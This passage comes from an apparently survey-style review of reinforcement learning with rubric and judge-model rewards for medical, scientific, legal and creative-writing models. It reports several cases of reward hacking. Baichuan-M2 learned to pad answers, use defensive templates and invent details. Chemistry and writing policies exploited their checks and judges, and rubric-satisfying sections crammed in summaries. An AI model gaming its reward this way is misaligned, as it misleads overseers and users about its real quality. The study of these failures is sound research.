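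A 400-token response receives a bonus of 0.2, and a 1,600-token response receives 0.1. Only responses that already score well on the rubric receive the bonus.

In the third stage, M2 questioned a simulated patient. A language model played the patient using a real, anonymized medical record and a personality and social background. Another component checked each of the patient's replies against the record, since earlier simulators had revealed too much or invented symptoms. The program took sections of these conversations, generated a rubric for M2's next reply, and rewarded M2 for meeting it.

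M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench and 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI reports 57.6 and 30.0 for its much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and 59.8 and 31.6 for o3. But M2's training rewards came from the same kind of weighted rubric as the test, also applied by a language model. The scores are also for the finished model, so they don't show how much the simulated patients contributed.

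Baichuan had medical specialists compare M2 with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred M2 more often than GPT-OSS-120B in every category, choosing it in 67% of evaluations for communication, 43% for diagnosis, 37% for treatment and 34% for safety. *Baichuan-M2* doesn't describe the comparison as blinded, and it attributes part of the advantage to M2's closer fit with Chinese clinical guidelines. M2 could have learned those guidelines from its medical texts instead of from the reward.

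### Better scores, more false statements

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), Baichuan's paper on M2's successor, describes M2's training method as highly susceptible to reward hacking. The policy had learned to write long answers, fall back on defensive templates and invent details. The rubrics depended only on the question, so they stayed the same while the policy learned to exploit them. For M3, an AI agent looks for hidden faults in high-scoring answers and drafts new criteria, which human experts review. Baichuan retires each criterion after the policy stops making the mistake it targets.

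Baichuan also changed the reward for conversations. With ordinary GRPO, M3 covered more of the required points but asked more repetitive questions, because one reward applied to the whole consultation. The new method reduces the reward only for the exchange that contains a fault. Suppose a group's rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one consultation earns 0.7. Its faultless exchanges get an advantage of (0.7 − 0.6)/0.1, or +1. If an exchange with a repeated question has its reward cut to a tenth, its advantage is (0.07 − 0.6)/0.1, or −5.3.

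The most informative part of the study concerns false statements. When Baichuan trained M3 on rubric rewards alone, its HealthBench score rose to about 0.68, while its rate of false or unsupported claims increased to about 8%. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same thing in their medical runs. Baichuan added a fact-checker that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence. A fixed penalty for faulty claims made M3 too cautious and lowered its HealthBench score, so the final version increases the penalty with the rubric score r:

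reward = r − λ × (weighted share of faulty claims), where λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(r − 0.85)))

At a rubric score of 0.75, λ is below 0.01, so false claims barely reduce the reward. At 0.95, λ is 0.99. If a fifth of the claims are faulty, answers with rubric scores of 0.75 and 0.95 both earn a reward of about 0.75, so adding detail no longer increases the reward. The weakness of this design is that a mediocre answer can contain many false claims with little penalty.

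| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual reward roughly halved M3's rate of faulty claims but lowered its HealthBench score by about one point, so the version with the higher score was the less accurate one. On HealthBench Hard, M3 scored 44.4, ahead of GPT-5.2's 42.0 but behind the 46.2 that *Baichuan-M2* had reported for the original GPT-5.

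The evidence for these gains comes only from automatic graders. The fact-checker used for the table was a more thorough version of the one used in training, so M3 may partly have learned what that kind of checker accepts. Baichuan also compared M3 with experienced physicians on taking a patient's history, and M3 scored more than 20 points higher. GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, graded the consultations by how many of about 29 checklist items they covered, which favours a model trained to be exhaustive over a doctor who asks only what seems necessary.

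### What physicians preferred

The largest comparison with human graders comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with those of several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of the physicians and the older models on every criterion, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed.

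The physician panel's judgements are much better evidence of good advice than a rubric score. However, OpenAI does not describe the panel as blinded, and physicians can often recognise a chatbot's style. The panel also judged written answers and did not observe whether patients understood the advice or recovered.

OpenAI separately reports, from automatic monitoring of ChatGPT, that the rate of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It credits the overall progress to better models and to the work of its physicians, whose feedback becomes rubrics, but does not say how much reinforcement learning contributed.

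### The contribution of reinforcement learning

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare it with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this for examination questions. It took 7B and 8B models that had already learned from worked solutions and compared further fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 7,627 difficult questions. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning consistently did better than either method alone.

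*Med-U1* (2025) found an exception in medical calculations, such as working out a risk score. For these, reinforcement learning alone was more stable and more accurate than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning added medical knowledge but interfered with the model's general reasoning, which calculation mostly depends on. When training M2, Baichuan similarly used fine-tuning for tasks that mainly need knowledge and reinforcement learning for those that need reasoning.

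The few direct comparisons of medical advice disagree. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric rewards beat imitation on HealthBench, where the judge used in training also graded the answers, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitation led to better decisions for patients. Reinforcement learning has clearly helped models answer examination questions, usually by a few points over good fine-tuning, but it is still unsettled whether it gives patients better advice than fine-tuning does. A comparison in which physicians grade both kinds of model without knowing which is which could settle this.

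## Does it work in the natural sciences and law?

Experiments can check answers in the natural sciences even when every expert is wrong, whereas in medicine a physician's opinion is often the best judgement available. But laboratory work is too slow and expensive to grade the thousands or millions of responses needed for training, so researchers use substitutes ranging from chemistry software to rubrics taken from published papers.

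### Chemistry that software can check

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, a 24B model from the research organisation FutureHouse. It answers each question with a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. Software can read this text and test many properties of the answer almost instantly. The 640,730 training problems cover 18 kinds of task, including these:

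| Task | What the answer must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's main product | Exact match with the recorded product |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | Valid structure with that formula |
| Work out the structure of a natural compound | Similarity of at least 0.7 (out of 1) to the true structure |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A predictive model finds the requested change, and software confirms the other constraints |
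| Find a one-step synthesis | The ingredients are on sale, and a predictive model expects the right product |
| Choose a molecule by toxicity, scent or another property | Match with the experimentally determined option |

The reward is normally 1 if the answer meets the conditions in the required format and 0 otherwise. Many of the tasks have more than one correct answer, so the policy can explore without memorizing an answer key, but it can also find chemically absurd answers. When Narayanan and colleagues tried simpler tests of plausibility, the policy added peroxide groups to reach the required number of oxygen atoms and hydrazine groups to raise solubility. They therefore required every ring and every small cluster of atoms in a proposed molecule to appear in a large set of known molecules. This check also rejects sound molecules that contain a new ring. The policy still overused nitro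 groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs, so in the last 50 steps they gave a bonus to correct answers without them.

Narayanan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on shortened chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, although R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks. They then trained seven specialist models with GRPO, fine-tuned one model on the specialists' correct responses, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

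On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after about 46,000 training reactions. The Molecular Transformer, a specialist model that is not a language model, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000. Its accuracy stayed below 30% when Narayanan and colleagues retrained it on their smaller dataset. However, ether0 did not learn chemistry from 46,000 reactions alone, since it started from a general language model whose training data probably included a lot of chemistry. On tasks with open answers, ether0 also beat general-purpose models of the time and four human experts, though the experts could use only a drawing program. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%.

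Reasoning clearly helped the model propose molecules with a given formula, but brought no clear benefit when it had to change a molecule's solubility. The training also removed the original model's ability to hold a conversation.

The same checks supplied the rewards and the test scores, and some show much more reliably than others whether an answer is right. Recorded reaction products come from experiments, but the check on a proposed synthesis relies on the Molecular Transformer, which was wrong on more than a third of the reactions in Narayanan and colleagues' own test. The Molecular Transformer may do better on the standard reactions that the synthesis problems call for, but only carrying out a synthesis can confirm that it works.

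### A predictor in place of an experiment

In cell biology, *rbio1*, by Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, uses a predictive model as the main source of reward. The paper trains another model, rBio, to answer questions such as whether switching off one gene in a liver-cancer cell line will change the activity of another. The reward can be 1 or 0 if a laboratory has measured the effect. Otherwise, it is the probability that the predictive model, a small neural network, assigns to rBio's answer. The predictive model learned from measurements in three cell lines and made predictions for a fourth.

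The table compares models on PerturbQA, a benchmark of measured effects. SUMMER is an existing system that looks up biological knowledge and puts it into a language model's prompt.

| Model | F1 | Real effects found | False alarms among non-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no further training | 0.231 | 52.9% | 48.5% |
| SUMMER | 0.695 | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| rBio, rewards from the predictor | 0.669 | 80.7% | 9.8% |
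| rBio, rewards from experiments | 0.750 | 82.7% | 6.1% |

When trained with the predictor, rBio found almost as many real effects as when trained on experiments, but it raised 60% more false alarms. Real effects are rare on this benchmark, so false alarms make up a large share of the effects that each model reports. The rates in the table imply a share of about 43% for the predictor-trained model and 31% for the experiment-trained model. Istrate and colleagues argue that missing an effect is worse for a laboratory than an occasional false alarm, which is plausible if the follow-up experiment is cheap.

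The experiment-trained model in the last row has an advantage in this comparison, because it had learned from measurements in all four cell lines. Models trained on measurements from fewer cell lines did about as well as those trained on the predictor. Prompting rBio to reason step by step raised the F1 score to 0.714 for the predictor-trained model and 0.786 for the experiment-trained model.

The advantage formula makes the predictor's errors more harmful than its probabilities suggest. Suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and two of four responses choose each answer. If we ignore the small rewards for format, GRPO rescales these probabilities into advantages of +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the same as if an experiment had shown that the answer was "yes". An uncertain prediction therefore changes the policy as much as an experimental result would, and a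 wrong one pushes the policy towards the wrong answer every time the question comes up.

Combining sources can correct some of this. With a fifth of the training data, a model trained on a random mixture of predictions and experimental results reached an F1 score of 0.648, while models trained on either source alone stayed below 0.59. Istrate and colleagues also rewarded the model for assigning high probability to facts in the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. The model then found more effects but raised more false alarms. This reward worked best at the beginning of training, followed by predictions or measurements to reduce the false alarms. Performance fell when the order was reversed.

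Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that such "soft" rewards could produce an inaccurate model, but reports that rBio outperformed baseline language models. This shows that rBio learned something useful, but the comparison with experimental rewards better measures the predictor's errors.

Measured results can also serve as rewards on a larger scale. *OwkinZero* (2025) reports a collection of more than 300,000 checkable questions on drug discovery, including the effects of drugs on cells. *PertMind* (2026) trained a model on measured responses of cells to interventions. After training, the model was better at predicting responses in cell types it had not seen, and it could infer which intervention had caused a change in a cell. But the untrained model had already reached correct conclusions in some of its samples, so the rewards may mainly have helped it use existing knowledge more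 reliably.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in medicine. Supervised fine-tuning improved results on familiar kinds of task but worsened them on unfamiliar ones, and reinforcement learning recovered the loss if the model already handled biological language well. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) points out that these models often receive several descriptions of the same gene, protein or cell, and that benchmark scores don't show which one they rely on.

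Researchers can grade a prediction about a past experiment against its recorded measurements. Testing a new molecule or drug target requires a new experiment, and none of the scores above comes from one.

### Research plans graded against published papers

No program can check whether a scientist's plan for an experiment is good. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) take their grading criteria from published papers. A language model reads a paper and writes a research goal, ten criteria that any good plan should meet, and a reference plan. The policy writes its own plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the original policy grades that plan using the criteria and the reference plan, so the grader has information that the policy lacks, even though both started as the same model.

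A plan earns credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justified and efficient. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the format. In early experiments without a length limit, the plans grew much longer.

Goel and colleagues trained a 30B Qwen3 model on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. They then asked 25 specialists to compare its plans with the original model's plans for 100 other goals. Three specialists compared the plans for each goal, and the study took 225 hours.

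| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Scientifically sound | 72.5% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This result is stronger evidence than a rubric score because specialists judged the plans. The average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only guess which would produce better results.

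The table also shows the grader's weakness. As training continued, the policy's copy gave the plans rising scores for efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used for the rewards, gave them falling scores. The specialists agreed with Claude on this point. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, when the plans began to accumulate unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 to avoid the worst of this.

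They repeated the training on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative fields. Three stronger models graded the plans, and scores rose by 12% to 22% in relative terms. These results are less certain because the same models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the specialists' on machine-learning plans (kappa 0.297). A model trained only on medical goals also improved on the other two collections, which suggests that it had learned general features of a thorough plan.

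Supervised fine-tuning on the reference plans lowered a 4B model's score from 12.0% to 3.4% of criteria met, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. But the reference plans were vague summaries that scored only 24.1%, so good plans written by scientists might have been much better examples to imitate.

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* addresses a more constrained kind of planning, the writing of laboratory protocols. Its reward scores the components of a protocol separately. The paper also introduces a dataset of over 12,000 protocols. A protocol has definite steps in a definite order, so it should be easier to compare with a reference than a research plan.

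### Rubrics from 100,000 documents

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to technical questions. They started with about 100,000 documents from a collection of the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions about them, each with 5 to 10 weighted grading criteria. During training, an 8B Llama model answered the questions without the source passage, and GPT-OSS-20B used the passage to grade its answers.

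The policy's score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The same judge gave both the rewards and these scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human check on it. Their better evidence comes from tests with fixed answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the score rose from 24.2%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 32.3%. That gain was 16 more correct answers out of 198, in a single training run. On two mathematics tests, the policy's scores rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points.

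Bhattarai and colleagues also give a reason to prefer many small verdicts to one overall rating. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the final reward is:

error variance of the reward = error variance of one criterion / M, where M = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

With ten equal weights, M is 10, so most of the noise averages out. With weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1, M is 1.9, because one criterion accounts for most of the score. Averaging doesn't help if the judge makes the same kind of mistake on every criterion.

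In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on the scientific and medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges, and changing only the judge substantially changed the results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Training that gave more weight to confident judges and left out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed outperformed training with any one judge on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

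### The reward and the hints

In physics and chemistry, *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* makes it possible to separate the effect of a rubric reward from the effect of showing the policy its mistakes. OpenAI's o3 wrote criteria for the facts and reasoning steps in a solution. A response that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward, even if its reasoning differs from the rubric's. When none of seven responses is perfect, the policy receives the criteria that the best response failed and rewrites that response, which then joins the group.

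The paper's reported gains in these subjects are relative. For the 7B model, the average percentages on two tests in each subject were:

| Training | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check of the final answer | 62.5 | 42.7 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 64.6 | 43.2 |
| Rubric reward | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| Rubric reward and rewriting | 65.9 | 46.3 |

The rubric reward accounts for most of the 3.4-point gain in physics, but the rewriting contributed more in chemistry. The first row is a weak baseline because the questions come from Ma and colleagues' collection, where rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. The rubric reward alone added less than a point in each subject compared with a judge that had the reference answer. The questions have known answers, so the results don't show how well rubrics work where no answer exists.

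*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes open-ended questions, and its rubric-based reward also explicitly accounts for whether the answer is correct. Its 4B model scored 63.2% on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. That score reflects changes to both the training data and the reward.

### Predicting judgments and answering exam questions

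Some legal tasks also have recorded answers that a program can compare with a model's prediction. Court records give the charge a defendant was convicted of and the sentence imposed, and bar-style exam questions have official answers. Briefs and letters of advice have no recorded answer to compare against.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, trained models for Chinese law. They began with 450 worked examples from DeepSeek's R1 and then ran GRPO on 6,981 problems from criminal cases and judicial exams. Their reward combines a check of the answer with a measure of how much the reasoning helped:

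reward = correctness × 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × gain)) + format reward

The gain is the average increase in the model's raw scores for the answer's tokens when its input includes its reasoning. For the first part of the reward, a correct answer receives 0.5 if the gain is 0, 0.73 if it is 5, and 0.27 if it is −5. An incorrect answer receives nothing for this part, however confident the model is.

The table shows percentages for the 7B model. The first column averages seven scores on five tasks, which include predicting charges and sentences, finding the relevant statutes and calculating amounts of money.

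| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Five legal tasks | Sentence prediction | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.4 | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's worked examples | 62.6 | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 63.7 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| LegalΔ | 71.4 | 64.8 | 78.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved results substantially on the five tasks and slightly on the exam questions. The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because reinforcement learning trained on thousands of additional problems. When Dai and colleagues removed the reasoning term from the reward for a 14B model, the average fell from 73.5% to 70.5%, and nearly three-quarters of that drop came from sentence prediction.

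A model can learn to predict the prison sentence courts usually impose for an offence without learning which facts legally justify it. The reasoning term in the reward does not fully solve this, because it rewards reasoning that makes the model more confident of the right answer, whether or not that reasoning would persuade a judge.

*Elevating Legal LLM Responses* (2025) comes closer to modeling the structure of an argument. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that predicts the chain of facts and rules in a lawyer's reply to a client's question. The predicted chain then guides the language model's answer. The reward still depends on a reply that a lawyer has already written. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning works for drafting new arguments than for predicting outcomes. The legal issue-tree study, which rewarded the quality of the reasoning, is encouraging,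 but it involved one small model.

### How far lawyers agree

A rubric reward for legal drafting needs criteria that lawyers accept and can apply consistently. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on both points. This Scale AI benchmark has 500 legal and 600 financial tasks written by 182 professionals. The tasks concern 114 countries and territories, and each has 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to 10. The legal criteria cover matters such as accuracy, procedure, applying the law to the facts, and warning about risk.

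Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but they agreed less about whether a response met them. On 101 tasks, two experts' verdicts had a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 with the experts and OpenAI's o4-mini 0.603, so a model can apply the criteria about as consistently as a second professional. However, a policy trained on these verdicts would learn from a standard that professionals often apply differently. The kappa figures also combine law and finance, so they don't show the level of agreement for law alone.

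Akyürek and colleagues use the criteria to test models, not to train them. In late 2025, the best model scored 0.50 on the full set of legal tasks and 0.37 on the hardest 250. Models often made inaccurate legal judgements or reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning. Rewarding only the conclusion would not correct the incomplete reasoning.

### Citations that exist and citations that fit

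Invented citations are among the easier errors to catch in legal answers, because courts and publishers keep records of cases and statutes. A database can check several parts of a legal answer, but each check leaves a question that a lawyer has to answer.

| Part of the answer | What a database can establish | What a lawyer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cited case | The case exists, and which court decided it | Whether it supports the point |
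| Quotation | The words appear in the judgment | Whether they were essential to the decision |
| Statute | Its wording on the relevant date | Whether it applies to these facts |
| Precedent | Whether a later court has overruled it | Whether the present case is different enough to escape it |

Looking up a source in a database is more reliable than asking a judge model whether it is real, since Farrow and colleagues' medical grader mistook some real studies for invented ones. A complete legal database would avoid that mistake, but an incomplete one would penalize the most obscure source a lawyer finds, which may also be the most useful.

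A reward for real citations alone would be easy to exploit, since the policy could attach a famous case to every sentence, so the reward also has to penalize irrelevant citations. PRBench includes negative criteria like this, such as one that deducts points if the response discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research answers, combines rubric scores with separate rewards for citations, and legal training could do the same. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest showing the judge model the relevant statutes and precedents during training, which would let it compare each claim with the source.

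### Experiments and courts

Another laboratory can retest a scientific prediction, and the result doesn't depend on how well the scientist argued for it. Developers can therefore improve a substitute reward by running more experiments where it is least reliable. For rBio, they can measure the effects for which the predictor's output is uncertain and replace those predictions with experimental results.

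A legal question is settled when a court with the authority to decide it has ruled and no further appeal is possible. Even then, the ruling may bind only one jurisdiction, and a later court or legislature can change the rule. Most legal advice never reaches a court, because good advice often prevents the dispute. When a case is decided, the result is a poor measure of the brief's quality, since the facts can outweigh the strength of the argument. Training on more rulings would make a model better at predicting courts' decisions, but a reward for good drafting would still have to come from lawyers' judgements of the argument.

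## Does it improve creative, long-form and persuasive writing?

No experiment can settle whether a short story or essay is well written. Some researchers instead build rewards from finished work that editors, prize juries and readers have approved, and they have found several ways to do this. Others rely on a language model's ratings, which often differ from the judgments of good readers. Persuasion is easier to test because researchers can measure whether people changed their minds.

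### Predicting the real next chapter

A good plan for a chapter should make the chapter that the author really wrote easier to predict. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, turned this idea into a reward. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measures how well it can predict the real chapter with and without the plan:

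improvement (%) = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

If the plan lowers perplexity from 12 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.7%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05% and 0.5 above that threshold, rising to 0.9 at 1% and to 1 at 2%. After training, the frozen model writes new chapters from the policy's plans.

The second model is frozen, so it can't learn to predict the chapter without the plan, and the policy can earn a reward only by producing a useful plan. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' work, the policy did learn to predict without its reasoning.

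Gurung and Lapata trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to plan chapters, using 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books, then asked people who work in creative writing to compare chapters written with and without its plans. They estimate that readers would prefer a chapter based on the trained model's plan over one written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and over one based on the untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. Each estimate is based on only 20 comparisons, so the second result could easily be due to chance. With a 3B model the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the chapters based on the untrained model's plans for creativity and language.

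Supervised fine-tuning on the same chapters did much worse. Readers would choose the trained policy's chapters over the fine-tuned model's 90% of the time, because the fine-tuned model repeated itself badly. But 22 books are very few for teaching a model to write novels by imitation, so a larger collection might have changed the result.

The reward correlated only loosely with readers' preferences (0.33 over 60 comparisons). It also gives a plan no credit for a good idea that the author didn't have. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reused the task with a reward that also depends on another, randomly chosen chapter, apparently so that a plan as vague as "the chapter is interesting" would get no reward. In Gurung and Lapata's first trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the models' chapters, so later trials compared only the models' chapters with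 each other.

### Judges that prefer machine prose

A judge could reward a good chapter that differs from the author's, but only if it can recognise one, and language models often can't. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) cites evidence that they prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. It tries to correct this with reward models trained on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert-edited version.

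*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well graders choose the best of four stories written from the same premise. Four language models voted on the right answers, and people checked the answers and decided the cases where the models strongly disagreed. A grader choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Grader | Best story chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | 24.0 |
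| Skywork-Reward 27B (general preferences) | 32.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B (general preferences) | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| StoryReward, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 |
| StoryReward, trained from Qwen3-8B | 75.0 |

Existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. The reward model trained on expert edits did no better than chance, although it had learned from paragraphs, not whole stories.

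Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. They first tried pairing human stories with machine-written ones. The model learned this quickly but performed poorly, because it could rely on surface differences. They therefore had one language model continue a story using the author's real continuation as a guide and another continue it without the guide, and they labelled the guided version as better. Other pairs came from readership figures, or from having a model damage one aspect of a human story, such as its ending. These methods supplied fewer than half of the pairs. In the rest, a language model had chosen between two machine-written stories, so StoryReward may have learned some of the language-model preferences it was meant to correct.

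Xia and colleagues used StoryReward to pick the best of several finished stories, and it generally chose better ones than other reward models did. Picking from a few stories gives the model writing them far less opportunity to exploit the grader than training against it for hundreds of steps would.

### Training against a judge of stories

Two papers from 2025 trained writing models against learned rewards. *Writing-Zero*, by Jia and colleagues, used a generative reward model that compares each response in a group with a reference response from the same group. *LongWriter-Zero* trained a 32B model with separate rewards for length, quality and format.

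A policy can satisfy a length reward by repeating itself, unless the quality reward detects repetition across thousands of words. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, later found that LongWriter-Zero overshot the requested length and repeated itself heavily. The model came last when a judge ranked stories by 14 models and by human authors. The test doesn't show which of the three rewards caused these problems.

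Rajendhran and colleagues trained a 9B Qwen3.5 model on 1,388 prompts, each reconstructed from a published short story, for just under $500. Gemini 3 Flash graded the policy's stories against a fixed rubric:

score = strengths (up to 100) − weaknesses (up to 151) + other merits (up to 8) − other faults (up to 8)

The strengths include character, voice and pacing. Some of the weaknesses, such as stock phrases and predictable plots, are typical of machine prose. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language after models trained towards the strengths began to produce it.

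In medicine, rubrics that mostly rewarded additions made answers longer. This rubric penalizes more than it rewards, which created an incentive to write shorter stories, because they have fewer sentences for a judge to fault. The training program therefore multiplies the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story of half the requested length keeps about 71% of its reward.

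The second part of the method addresses groups in which all the stories are about equally good. The policy writes five stories, and the program adds the published human story as a sixth member of the group. Its advantage is:

advantage of the human story = α × (its reward − mean of the policy's rewards) / standard deviation of the policy's rewards

Here α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the policy's rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human story earns 0.7. Once α reaches 0.4, the human story's advantage is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 1.2, so the update makes that story more probable. The mean excludes the human story's reward, so the policy's own better stories still receive positive advantages.

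GPT-5.4 graded the results with the same rubric. No training story was longer than 4,000 words, so the last column shows whether the skill extends to longer work.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO with the judge | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with the judge and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |

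Human stories scored 68.7 overall. The judge's reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the human stories helped mainly at the longest lengths. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Two human raters also compared the models' responses to 60 prompts blind. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win. Against the larger 27B version of Qwen3.5 it won 51.2%, effectively a tie. Gemini 3 Flash, which also supplied the training rewards, had given it a much clearer lead over the 27B model, equivalent to a win rate of about 68%, though on different prompts.

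The raters liked the trained model's voice and its attention to the prompt, but complained of contradictory details and heavy, strained language full of jargon. One story about a synthesizer enthusiast includes the line "The air smelled like ozone, stale ramen broth, and overheated capacitors". The model evidently still produced overwrought language despite the penalty for it.

### How many critiques a judge needs

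Expert feedback could improve a small judge model that grades writing poorly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how many expert critiques this would take. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert, writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100 for each story it reviewed.

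Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points, but needed on the order of 100,000 graded stories. Ye and Benton measured how much of this gain they could recover with methods that used less expert feedback. Training with the small judge and no help from the expert recovered 8% before the policy began to exploit the judge. When Opus condensed some of its critiques into a rubric for the small judge, training recovered up to 35% of the gain, or about 14 points, with around 3,000 critiques. Revising the rubric further hardly helped.

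Fine-tuning the small judge on the critiques worked better. It recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer critiques than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The written reasons were essential. The policy exploited a judge trained only on the expert's scores in fewer than 200 steps in each round, while a judge trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both.

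Even the smallest fine-tuning run would require a lot of work from human editors. It began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each later round. At 20 minutes per story, the first batch alone would take an editor 1,000 hours. Because the expert was a language model, the experiment shows how efficiently one model can be trained to match another's preferences, but it doesn't show that readers would like the resulting stories.

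Reinforcement learning can also train models to give feedback on stories. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three reward models on 1,920 pieces of human-rated feedback. These score whether feedback identifies the story's main problem, is specific to the story, and would help improve the story. Human judges preferred the trained model's feedback to that of several strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Concrete suggestions for revision mattered most. Such feedback leaves the writing to a person, and it may be easier to grade than a story because readers can check whether a stated problem exists.

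### Teaching rubrics to prefer expert writing

Meta researcher Jason Weston made the boldest claim in this area in September 2026, when he wrote on X, "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)" (Novaknown, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). "AI slop" is a common name for fluent but poor machine prose. Li, Jin and colleagues gave a full account of the work a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

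The researchers took published computer-science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then judged which version was better, seeing each pair in both orders. The machine-written section won 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writing model and the judge. When the judges used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had designed for each section, the machine-written version won every time.

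The problem was that the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results a section should mention. A model could satisfy them by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into its introduction, while the human author lost points for leaving details out on purpose.

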